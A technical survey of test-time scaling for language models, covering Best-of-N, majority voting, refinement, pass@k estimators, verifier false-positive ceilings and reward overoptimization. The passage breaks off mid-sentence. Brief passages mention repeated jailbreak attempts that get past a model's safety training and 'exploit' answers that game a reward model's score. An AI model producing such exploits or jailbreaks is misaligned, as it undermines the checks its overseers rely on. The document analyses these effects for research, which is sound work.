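# Sampling, verifying and refining hypotheses at test time, and the loss of diversity in search

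## Background: generating, checking and refining hypotheses

A language model can attempt the same problem many times. It may write a hundred answers instead of one and use some check to select which to keep, or it may revise a single answer repeatedly. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses in this way after its ordinary training has ended, and *test-time scaling* means improving performance by using more of it. A *candidate*, or *hypothesis*, is a complete proposed answer that can be checked, such as a program, a proof or an explanation. A *verifier* is anything that scores candidates or accepts and rejects them.

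*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) divides the field in the usual way. Parallel methods sample independent answers and try to select the best, while sequential methods use the extra compute on individual answers. Many systems do both.

### A puzzle with a hidden rule

Suppose that someone has a rule for turning one list of numbers into another and reveals only two cases of it:

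- 6 9 2 1 5 8 7 2 becomes 6 9 1 5 8 7 2
- 7 8 0 2 6 becomes 7 8 2 6

The task is to predict what becomes of 4 2 8 0 1 2. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, gave puzzles of this kind to a language model. They had it propose rules in plain language and turn the rules into Python programs, which they then ran on the known pairs. The lists above come from a sample problem that Wang and colleagues print. The real tasks in that dataset supply eight pairs to work from, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Here are five rules that a model might plausibly propose:

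| Candidate rule | First pair | Second pair | Prediction for 4 2 8 0 1 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the third item | fits | fits | 4 2 0 1 2 |
| Remove the first number smaller than the one before it | fits | fits | 4 8 0 1 2 |
| Remove the number that follows the largest | fits | fits | 4 2 8 1 2 |
| Remove the smallest number | fails | fits | 4 2 8 1 2 |
| Remove the first copy of a repeated number | fits | fails | 4 8 0 1 2 |

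Suppose the true rule is to remove the third item. Two other rules also fit everything the solver has seen, but they lead to different wrong predictions.

### How a model samples an answer

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks one token and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

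If the decoder takes the most probable token at every step ("greedy decoding"), repeated runs give the same answer, apart from small numerical differences between machines. More often, it draws a token at random. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe this as picking a random number between 0 and 1 on a line divided into segments, with longer segments for more probable tokens. A new random number can land in a different segment and select a different token. Since each chosen token changes the scores of all later ones, one early difference can lead two runs to entirely different programs.

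*Temperature*, written $T$, controls how even the probabilities are. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example with four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. These could be the scores of four possible next words after the model has begun its answer to the puzzle with "Remove the". The last column is the chance that two separate runs pick different words at this point.

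| Temperature | "third" | "first" | "smallest" | "last" | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.68 |

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that small values of the temperature $T$ favour high-probability tokens, while large values promote diversity. Large values also raise the risk of errors, because a program of two hundred tokens takes two hundred draws and one bad draw can break it. Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of tokens at each step. Raising it makes unlikely ideas appear more often, but only if the model's distribution already contains them.

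### Choosing among independent candidates

*Best-of-N* draws N candidates independently from the same prompt and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. In the puzzle, the score could be the number of known pairs that a program reproduces. Of the five rules in the table, this score eliminates two and leaves the other three tied, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

*Majority voting* needs no verifier. It runs every sampled program on the new list and returns the most common output. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to written reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sample many chains of reasoning and return the most common final answer. They hypothesize that correct chains, even when they take different routes, agree on the answer more than mistaken ones do. In the table's example, voting fails if each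 of the five rules is sampled once, because two wrong predictions get two votes each and the right one gets only one. Voting also requires answers that can be compared for equality, so it suits numbers and program outputs better than explanations.

### Building on earlier work

*Verifier-guided search* scores candidates before they are complete. The model might write its reasoning on the puzzle one line at a time. Several partial solutions begin with "each output is one item shorter" and "the missing items are 2 and 0", but one continues with "both stood third" and another with "both are small". In *beam search*, a verifier scores the partial solutions and the model extends only the best few. Half a program can't be run on the known pairs, so the scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a verifier trained to score intermediate steps. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity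 for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats beam search and Best-of-N as cases of one algorithm that differ in how often the verifier is used. In Best-of-N, it scores only complete solutions.

*Refinement* makes a new candidate from an earlier one, usually with feedback on its faults. In the loop that Wang, Zelikman and colleagues describe, the model first writes several programs, and the loop stops if one of them reproduces every known pair. Otherwise the model replaces each program with a revised version, using either the program's error message or a pair it got wrong and the output it gave instead. After a preset number of rounds, the loop returns the program that reproduces the most pairs.

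When "remove the smallest number" goes through this loop, the program removes the 1 on the first pair, and the model is shown the mismatch. The model could then drop the idea and try a rule based on positions. It could also keep the idea that small numbers are removed and patch the rule to "remove the first number below 3". The patched program reproduces both pairs but wrongly predicts 4 8 0 1 2 for the new list.

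Feedback can also come from the model itself. In the method of Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it. With $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for a draft, $f_t$ for the feedback on it and $p$ for the instruction to refine, the model $M$ produces

$$y_{t+1} = M(p, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t).$$

The history stays in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes, but this also makes every draft after the first build on earlier ones. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop, in which the model sees only the question and its current solution $y$ and decodes greedily. If $F$ is one such revision, the loop has reached a *fixed point* when $F(y) = y$, meaning that the model has reproduced its solution token for token. Further rounds would do the same, whether or not the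 solution is correct.

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, compare refining a single candidate to hill climbing, which can stop at a local optimum. Refining several candidates in parallel lowers that risk, but the search cannot recover a candidate it drops early. Tree search keeps old branches and can return to them, but it requires considerably more computation.

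*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of scored candidates and has a model modify or combine selected ones. In the puzzle, "remove the smallest number" and "remove the first copy of a repeated number" each reproduce one of the two pairs. A model asked to combine them might write "remove the first copy of a repeated number, or the smallest number if none repeats". This offspring is also wrong, but it reproduces both pairs and so displaces its parents. A search's *selection pressure* is how strongly it favours its highest-scoring candidates as the basis for new ones. Under strong pressure, descendants of the offspring could soon fill the population before it includes any rule based on position.

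### What a check can establish

Tests and proof checkers are *exact* verifiers. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. This establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what they intended. Running a program on a known input-output pair shows how it behaves on that pair, but not on other inputs. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) stress in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that input-output examples under-specify a program. A wrong candidate that passes the check is a *false positive*.

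One well-chosen extra pair, showing that 1 2 3 4 becomes 1 2 4, would eliminate every wrong rule mentioned so far, including the patched program and the evolved one. In a scientific problem, the equivalent of such a pair is an experiment, which takes time and money.

In many tasks, candidates can't be checked by running them, so the verifier is a model. *STEC* (2026) separates verifiers that need training from those that do not. Those that need training include *outcome reward models*, which score complete solutions, and process reward models. The others reuse an existing model as a judge. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) describes *generative verifiers*, which write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. A system can therefore generate several verifications of the same candidate, but it has to weigh the compute they use against the compute needed to generate more candidates.

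All such scores are estimates. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) labelled a training solution correct whenever it reached the right final answer, so some solutions with flawed reasoning were labelled correct. A search that picks the highest-scoring candidate out of thousands will also tend to pick one whose score is too high.

### Coverage, conversion and variety

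*Coverage*, which the literature also writes as pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct. It describes what the model can produce, as if a perfect judge stood ready to find the right candidate. *Conversion* covers the rest. *ODSA* (2026), which presents a system of worker models under an orchestrator, defines it as the probability that the final answer is correct given that the pool holds a correct candidate. As long as the final answer always comes from the pool,

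$$\Pr(\text{final answer correct}) = \text{coverage} \times \text{conversion}.$$

The pool of five rules in the table contains the correct one, the third-item rule. Best-of-N scores the rules on the two known pairs and leaves three tied, so a random choice among them is correct one time in three. If the third-item rule were not in the pool, no verifier, however accurate, could select it.

*Breadth* is effort spent on new candidates, and *depth* is effort spent on improving existing ones. Sixteen calls to a model can produce sixteen fresh programs, or four programs with three revisions each. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes a mixture of the two, in which the verifier picks the best answer within each chain of revisions and then the best across the chains. The number of calls is only a rough measure of effort, because to revise an attempt the model has to read it as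 well as write a new one. Revisions in a chain must also run one after another, while fresh samples can run in parallel, so two plans that use the same number of arithmetic operations may take very different amounts of time.

Breadth helps less if the new candidates are all alike. One program may copy the list while skipping position three, and another may implement the same idea with different code by joining the part before that position to the part after it. An *approach* is the high-level strategy behind a candidate. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) defines approach-level diversity as variation in solution strategies beyond differences in wording, notation or exposition. *Diversity collapse* is a fall in the number of distinct approaches that a search still produces. In the puzzle, a collapsed search would produce a long run of programs that all remove small numbers, each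 with a slightly different threshold. One proposed remedy is a *curiosity bonus*, an extra reward for outputs that a learned predictor predicts poorly or that differ from earlier ones.

Training can narrow a model's range of outputs before any search begins, so the search may not be the only cause of lost diversity. A *base* model has only learned to predict text, an *instruct* model has been trained further to follow instructions, and an *RLVR* model has been trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check of the model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows models through such stages to find where diversity is lost.

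### Where the methods came from

Inferring programs from examples is older than language models. Excel's FlashFill, which guesses a text transformation from a few filled-in cells, is based on work from 2011. In July 2021, Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced Codex, a model for writing Python, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They sampled up to a hundred programs per problem and used unit tests to find the ones that worked. For users without tests, they proposed ranking the samples by the average log-probability that the model assigned to each sample's tokens.

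Cobbe and colleagues applied the scheme to school mathematics in October 2021, using a trained verifier instead of tests. Their paper already has a section headed "Test Time Compute", and they warn that the diversity of a model's solutions begins to collapse if it is trained on the task for too long. In early 2022, Li and colleagues introduced AlphaCode, which sampled up to a million programs per problem and kept those that passed the example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the remaining programs by their behaviour on extra inputs, so that its ten permitted submissions would not include programs that did the same thing. Self-consistency, introduced a few weeks later, needs no verifier when answers can be counted, because it picks the most common one.

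Self-Refine, in March 2023, shifted the focus from sampling more answers to revising one. Later that year, *Hypothesis Search* and *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* combined generating, checking and refining in methods for finding rules. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, a model proposes rules in words, a symbolic interpreter applies them exactly and filters them, and the model then refines the selected rules.

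### The next unit of compute

The open problem is how to divide compute among generating new hypotheses, checking them better and refining existing ones. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) considers whether the next unit of compute should go to another candidate, a more reliable way of selecting, or a different base model. When a search fails, *CoBa* (2026) recommends generating more candidates if none was correct, and improving verification if the system missed a correct one. This diagnosis requires the correct answer, which is unknown during the search, as Bilal and colleagues point out. Until the search ends, the decision has to rest on signals the system can observe, such as scores, agreement among candidates, or a revision that no longer changes anything. These signals can be inconclusive. In the list puzzle, a solver whose program reproduces both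 pairs cannot tell from those pairs alone whether the program is the correct rule.

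## Theory: how success grows with the number of samples and the quality of the check

If the check is perfect, a search's success rate equals its coverage, which for independent samples depends on one number: $p$, the probability that a single candidate is correct. One candidate is wrong with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent candidates are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$. Therefore

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

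With $p=0.01$, a hundred candidates give coverage of about 63%. Reaching 50% takes 69 candidates, and reaching 95% takes about 300. More generally, when $p$ is small, $1/p$ candidates give coverage of about 63% and $3/p$ give about 95%.

### Estimating coverage from a finite sample

In an experiment, $p$ is unknown, so we have to estimate coverage from $n$ candidates for a problem, $c$ of which are correct. For some $k$ smaller than $n$, replacing $p$ with $c/n$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. Coverage is a concave function of $p$, so an underestimate of $p$ lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it. If the true $p$ is 0.01 and $n$ is 200, the estimated coverage at $k=100$ is about 55% on average, while the true coverage is 63%.

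The Codex paper by Chen and colleagues supplied an estimator without this bias:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ candidates, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct candidate. Each group of $k$ is a fair sample of that size, so averaging over all the groups gives an unbiased estimate. If 2 of 200 candidates are correct and $k$ is 100, the fraction is $(100\cdot 99)/(200\cdot 199)$, or about 0.25, and the estimate is $1 - 0.25$, or about 75%.

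The formula cannot estimate success for $k>n$. It also returns zero for any problem with no correct candidate in the sample, which is weak evidence that $p=0$. When $p=0.001$, 200 draws contain no correct candidate 82% of the time.

### Why the average curve is slower

Benchmark coverage is an average over many problems, and it does not follow the formula with the mean $p$ substituted for $p$. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have $p=0.1$ and half have $p=0.001$, so the mean is 0.0505. The table compares this benchmark's coverage with that of one in which every problem has $p=0.0505$.

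| Samples per problem | Half at 0.1, half at 0.001 | All at 0.0505 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 100% |

The easy half of the mixed benchmark is solved well before the hundredth sample, and all later progress comes from problems that need about a thousand samples each. The mixed benchmark therefore takes about 2,300 samples to reach 95%, while the uniform one takes 58.

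Real benchmarks hold problems of every difficulty, and their averages often follow a regular curve. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that a power law often describes the logarithm of average coverage:

$$-\log(\text{average coverage}) \approx a\,k^{-b},$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted for each model and benchmark. This is odd at first sight, because on any single problem the chance of failure falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked that it does so on 128 competition mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts, where the repeated attempts were tries at getting past a model's safety training. They then traced the power law to the spread of $p$ across problems.

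Suppose that near zero the density of problems with single-attempt success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$, with constant $C$. For large $k$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, so the expected share of unsolved problems is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, C p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant once $b$ is fixed. When nearly everything is solved, this share is almost the same as $-\log(\text{average coverage})$. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires a density of this shape near zero.

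Roughly, $k$ samples solve most problems with $p$ above $1/k$ and few of those far below it, so the curve shows how many problems have $p$ just below $1/k$. If $p$ is spread evenly near zero, then $b=1$ and doubling the samples halves the unsolved share. If many hard problems have $p$ very close to zero and $b=0.25$, halving the unsolved share takes sixteen times as many samples.

The power law fails when there is no tail of very hard problems. Attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct improved faster than any power law because they succeeded on every prompt within the budget, leaving no such tail. Any finite benchmark must eventually show something similar, once its hardest solvable problem determines the rate of improvement, though problems with $p=0$ will remain unsolved.

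This account also suggests a better way to forecast the curve, which is to fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculate the curve from it. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this instead of extending the curve, the relative error fell about tenfold on synthetic data with a known exponent. The fit still has to assume the distribution's shape for success rates below $1/n$, where the data show only how many problems there are.

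### Repetition and rare approaches

A pool full of near-copies doesn't violate the coverage formula. If each draw is correct with probability $p$ independently of the others, then $k$ draws all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, whether they repeat one mistake or make $k$ different ones, since $p$ already accounts for the repetition.

Low diversity lowers coverage by pushing $p$ towards zero on some problems. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark can be solved only by one approach and half only by another, and a model succeeds one time in ten when it picks the right approach. If it picks each approach half the time, $p$ is 0.05 on every problem and coverage at 100 samples is 99%. If it picks the first approach 98% of the time, $p$ is 0.098 on half the problems and 0.002 on the rest. Average accuracy on a single try is still 5%, but coverage at 100 samples drops to 59%.

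Independence fails when candidates share a random choice, as they do under refinement. Suppose the even-handed model first samples one outline, then writes all 100 programs to follow it. Half the time the outline is wrong for the problem and all 100 programs fail, so coverage cannot exceed 50%, even though each program taken alone still has a 5% chance of being correct.

### The ceiling set by false positives

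Now let the check make mistakes. It accepts a correct candidate with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A random candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $pt$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. Among accepted candidates, the share that is correct is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The share of accepted candidates that are correct does not depend on the number of samples, though more sampling does make it more likely that at least one candidate passes the check. Suppose 1% of candidates are correct ($p=0.01$), and the check accepts every correct candidate ($t=1$) and 2% of wrong ones ($f=0.02$). The share is then $0.01/0.0298$, or about 34%. The next table is for a system that returns a randomly chosen accepted candidate, or nothing if none passes.

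| Candidates | Coverage | Conversion | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 92% | 9% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 32% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 34% | 34% | 66% |

Coverage climbs to 100% while conversion sinks towards the ceiling. Writing the share as odds shows what would raise it:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}.$$

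The share of accepted candidates that are correct depends on the check only through the ratio $t/f$. A stricter check that rejects half of the correct candidates but accepts only 0.5% of the wrong ones raises this share from 34% to 50%, but it requires more sampling. To reach 90% with $t=1$, the false acceptance rate has to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a ninth of $p$, so the check has to be better when correct answers are rarer.

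A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent checks, each with $f=0.02$, would together let through 0.04% of wrong candidates and raise the share to 96%. Running the same unit tests twice would change nothing. Experiments would have to show whether repeated verdicts from a model judge are more like independent checks or repeated unit tests. The ceiling also assumes that the system has no other way to choose among accepted candidates, so majority voting among them could sometimes beat it. With a proof checker, $f$ is zero and the ceiling disappears.

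### When resampling stops paying

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this ceiling can prevent a weak model from ever matching a strong one. If the strong model's accuracy on a single try exceeds the accuracy of the weak model's *accepted* answers, no amount of resampling lets the weak model catch up. They tested this on two sets of short Python problems, using the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to judge whether solutions were correct. The weaker the model, the more often a solution that passed the original tests was wrong, and several models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-try accuracy even with unlimited samples.

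They speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. Part of the effect follows from the formula alone, since a lower $p$ with the same $f$ lowers the share of accepted solutions that are correct. A subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the result.

Their second claim is that the best number of attempts is finite and often small, even if computation is free. They explain this with a model that has two kinds of task. In the model, which uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with a probability $p=0.87$ that an attempt is correct, and the rest are hard, with $p=0.13$. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of wrong ones. A solution that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the task is probably hard, so a solution that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time.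 This falls to 42% on the third attempt.

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, it is best to give up after two attempts. If the penalty is ten times the reward, it is best not to try at all. In the experiments, with a penalty four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

This downturn depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If it is no worse, another attempt can only help, and success rises to its ceiling and stays there. False positives built up much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families than for Llama 3.1 70B, so many more attempts were worthwhile with those families when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

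### Why the highest score is too high

Best-of-N with a learned score carries a further risk. Unlike an accept-or-reject check, which treats all accepted candidates alike, it selects the candidate with the highest score, which may be high because the candidate is good or because the score is wrong.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start from the simplest case, in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both have a normal distribution, then on average a fraction

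$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the winner's lead over an average candidate is real. With equal variances, the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 units above average, where one unit is the standard deviation of true quality, but is only about 1.8 units better. This is disappointing but harmless, since the best of 1,000 is better still, at about 2.3 units.

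Quality falls as $N$ grows only if scoring errors are larger or more systematic at the top of the score range. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct, and that one in a thousand is an exploit, a worthless answer containing something that earns it the highest score. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the pool contains a correct answer and no exploits, which has probability $0.999^N-0.799^N$. Success rises from 20% with one sample to 97% with 24, then falls to 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. The coverage formula gives the chance of drawing an exploit just as it gives the chance of drawing a correct answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that Best-of-N returns only what the original model can produce, so finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws.

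### How far selection moves the output

Researchers measure the strength of this selection by how far it shifts the distribution of outputs. An output's rank $u$ is the fraction of the model's samples that score below it. The rank of a single sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of $N$ samples has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so selection multiplies the probability of an output of rank $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$, which is at most $N$.

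The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected outputs. Since the average of $\log u$ among them is $-1/N$, it equals

$$\log N+(N-1)\left(-\frac1N\right)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to 3.6 for $N=100$ and 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$, so each tenfold increase in sampling adds only about 2.3.

The derivation treats ranks as continuous, as if the model never produced the same output twice. For years papers used the formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most make it always give the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $N$ becomes. The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely among the $N$ samples, but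 it can be far too high for a model that keeps giving the same few answers.

Gao and colleagues used the formula to chart overoptimization. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones on its preferences. As $N$ grew, the true reward of the selected answers first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, it followed

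$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. They settled on this form using $N$ up to 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, where it held. The constants depended on the size of the smaller reward model.

### When a larger N hurts

A fitted curve does not say what must happen in general. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on the shortfall in true reward compared with some better strategy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

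$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error of the score on the model's ordinary outputs. $C$ measures how much more often the better strategy gives its answers than the model does. Huang and colleagues also call this coverage, but it is different from pass@k. If the better strategy keeps the model's correct answers and discards the rest, $C$ equals $1/p$, and the first term requires $N$ to be large compared with $1/p$.

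The second term comes from the multiplier. Selection multiplies any output's probability by at most $N$, so if the mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary outputs, it is at most $N\varepsilon^2$ on selected ones. The average error on selected outputs can therefore be as large as $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$.

The two terms balance when $N$ is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. If the score's errors are eight times smaller, this $N$ is about four times larger and the bound on the shortfall is four times smaller. Huang and colleagues show that Best-of-N can't do better in general, by constructing cases in which the shortfall grows with $\sqrt N$. These are worst cases, with the errors concentrated on rare answers that score highly, so they do not imply that every reward model fails at some practical value of $N$.

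The proposed remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, keeps the strength of selection independent of the number of samples. It accepts answers with a probability that grows with how far their score exceeds a threshold, rather than taking the top-scoring one, and a fixed setting caps how much it can favour any answer. More samples then cannot push performance below a guaranteed minimum, and with the right setting no method could guarantee a higher one. That setting depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown, so it still needs tuning.

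The quality of the score depends in turn on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a reward model can support if it has learned from $M$ pairwise comparisons. In their model, true rewards have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the greatest possible gain at divergence $K$ is roughly

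$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log M\}}.$$

Selection beyond $K\approx\log M$ cannot bring further gains, because the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are best. Adding comparisons helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

They tested the prediction with $N$ up to 8,192, treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The peak reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest reward model, though, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so those runs do not show which form is correct. The square root form fitted better for the larger reward models.

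### Choosing N from logged data

The winner's score keeps rising with $N$, so we can't tell from the score when $N$ has become too large. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this on 1,319 school mathematics problems with 512 stored answers each. When one older reward model scored the answers, the winner's score rose with $N$ for all three language models tested, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

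Their method, BoN-DR, finds a suitable $N$ from a log that contains one answer per prompt and its true outcome, such as whether it was correct. It also draws a pool of fresh answers to each prompt, whose outcomes it does not need. For each candidate value of $N$ it estimates the average outcome in two steps. First it predicts the outcome of the Best-of-N winner, averaging over all groups of $N$ answers from the pool, much as the pass@k estimator averages over groups of $k$. Then it corrects the prediction with the logged outcomes. In simplified form, a logged answer of rank $u$ with true outcome $y$ and predicted outcome $\hat y$ contributes

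$$Nu^{N-1}(y-\hat y).$$

The weight is the multiplier from the divergence calculation. Computing it requires only the answer's rank among fresh samples, so the method works for models whose interface hides their probabilities.

The correction removes the bias of a poor predictor, but it is noisy when $N$ is large. In a simulation at $N=256$, predictions alone were off by 0.369 on average and BoN-DR by 0.003, but BoN-DR's 95% confidence interval was 0.455 wide, compared with 0.052 at $N=8$. The interval is wide because the estimate depends mostly on a few logged answers. At $N=256$, an answer that beats 99% of samples has a weight of about 20, while one of middling rank has a weight of practically zero.

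Schweisthal and colleagues therefore offer two rules for choosing $N$. Value Maximization picks the $N$ with the highest estimated outcome. Safe Improvement picks the $N$ whose gain over a single sample has the highest lower confidence bound, and stays with one sample if no bound is positive. With enough logged data, Safe Improvement does at least as well as a single sample with a probability the user sets, such as 95%. For Qwen3.5-4B with the older reward model, always using $N=256$ often did harm, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than Value Maximization. Both rules choose one $N$ for all prompts, although the point at which more samples start to hurt can vary by prompt.

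## Theory: dividing effort between new hypotheses and refinement

The formulas so far mostly concern new samples from the same prompt. Whether part of the budget is better spent on refinement depends on how often the model finds a good approach and how well it carries one out.

### Finding a good approach and staying with it

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, give these two abilities separate numbers. A model picks approach $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and then succeeds with probability $\theta_i$, so a fresh candidate is correct with probability

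$$\bar\theta=\sum_i \pi_i\theta_i.$$

This is the $p$ of the coverage formula. Now suppose a search can afford $N$ candidates. It spends a share $\alpha$ of them on exploration, which means fresh draws, and the rest on further attempts within the best approach it has found. Call that approach's two probabilities $\pi_*$ and $\theta_*$. If the further attempts are independent, they do at least as well as $N$ fresh candidates when

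$$(1-\theta_*)^{(1-\alpha)N}\le(1-\bar\theta)^N.$$

Let $R=\log(1-\theta_*)/\log(1-\bar\theta)$. One attempt within the best approach is then worth $R$ fresh candidates, because $1-\theta_*=(1-\bar\theta)^R$. The inequality becomes $(1-\alpha)R\ge1$, which sets an upper limit on exploration:

$$\alpha\le 1-\frac1R.$$

The search also has to find the approach. All $\alpha N$ fresh candidates miss it with probability $(1-\pi_*)^{\alpha N}$, and keeping this below some tolerance $\eta$ sets a lower limit:

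$$\alpha\ge\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{N\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_*}}\approx\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{N\pi_*}.$$

Proposition 1 of the paper combines the two limits. Suppose a model picks one approach 5% of the time and succeeds with it half the time, while everything else it tries fails. Then $\bar\theta$ is 0.025 and $R$ is about 27, so the upper limit is 0.96. Finding the approach with 95% confidence takes 59 fresh candidates, whatever the budget. With $N=100$, the exploration share must therefore lie between about 0.58 and 0.96. With $N=16$, no share works because the budget is smaller than 59.

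The proposition assumes that the search always recognises the best approach. This is a strong assumption, since any candidate that still needs refining has so far failed. The next table shows how much the result depends on this assumption in the example with $N=100$. Unlike the proposition, the table also includes the cases in which an exploratory candidate is itself correct.

| Fresh candidates | Refinements | Success if the search recognises the good approach | Success if it refines a failed candidate at random |
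|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 93 | 7 | 99% | 91% |
| 59 | 41 | 95% | 78% |
| 20 | 80 | 64% | 41% |

A few refinements at the end remove most of the remaining failures if recognition is perfect, but every refinement in this example lowers the chance of success if it is not.

Choraria and colleagues call their conditions necessary for refinement to be worthwhile, but that depends on requiring 95% confidence. With a budget of 16 and perfect recognition, 13 fresh candidates followed by three refinements succeed 46% of the time, compared with 33% for 16 fresh candidates. The first strategy does better even though its search misses the good approach in half of all runs.

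If the model already picks the good approach 90% of the time, one attempt within it is worth only 1.16 fresh candidates, so concentrating on it gains little. Choraria and colleagues nevertheless expect refinement to suit models with low diversity, and their measurements mostly support this. They reason that such a model has already found all the approaches it will find and can improve only by executing them better. This requires feedback to raise $\theta_*$ itself. The proposition takes the raised value as given and assumes that each refinement step brings the same expected improvement, although they concede that returns probably diminish.

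### Learning from a failed attempt

The refinement attempts are also unlikely to be independent. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the weakness of sequential sampling to models exploring less once they condition on their earlier answers.

This isn't inherent to sequential search. *Failing to Explore* (2026) points out that a single search could make every query that several parallel threads would make with the same total budget, so its best possible result is at least as good. It could also use earlier results to choose later queries.

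One thing a failure can teach is that the approach was wrong. In a second model, Choraria and colleagues let a solver that has failed either keep its approach or switch to another at random. With two attempts, switching raises the chance of success when

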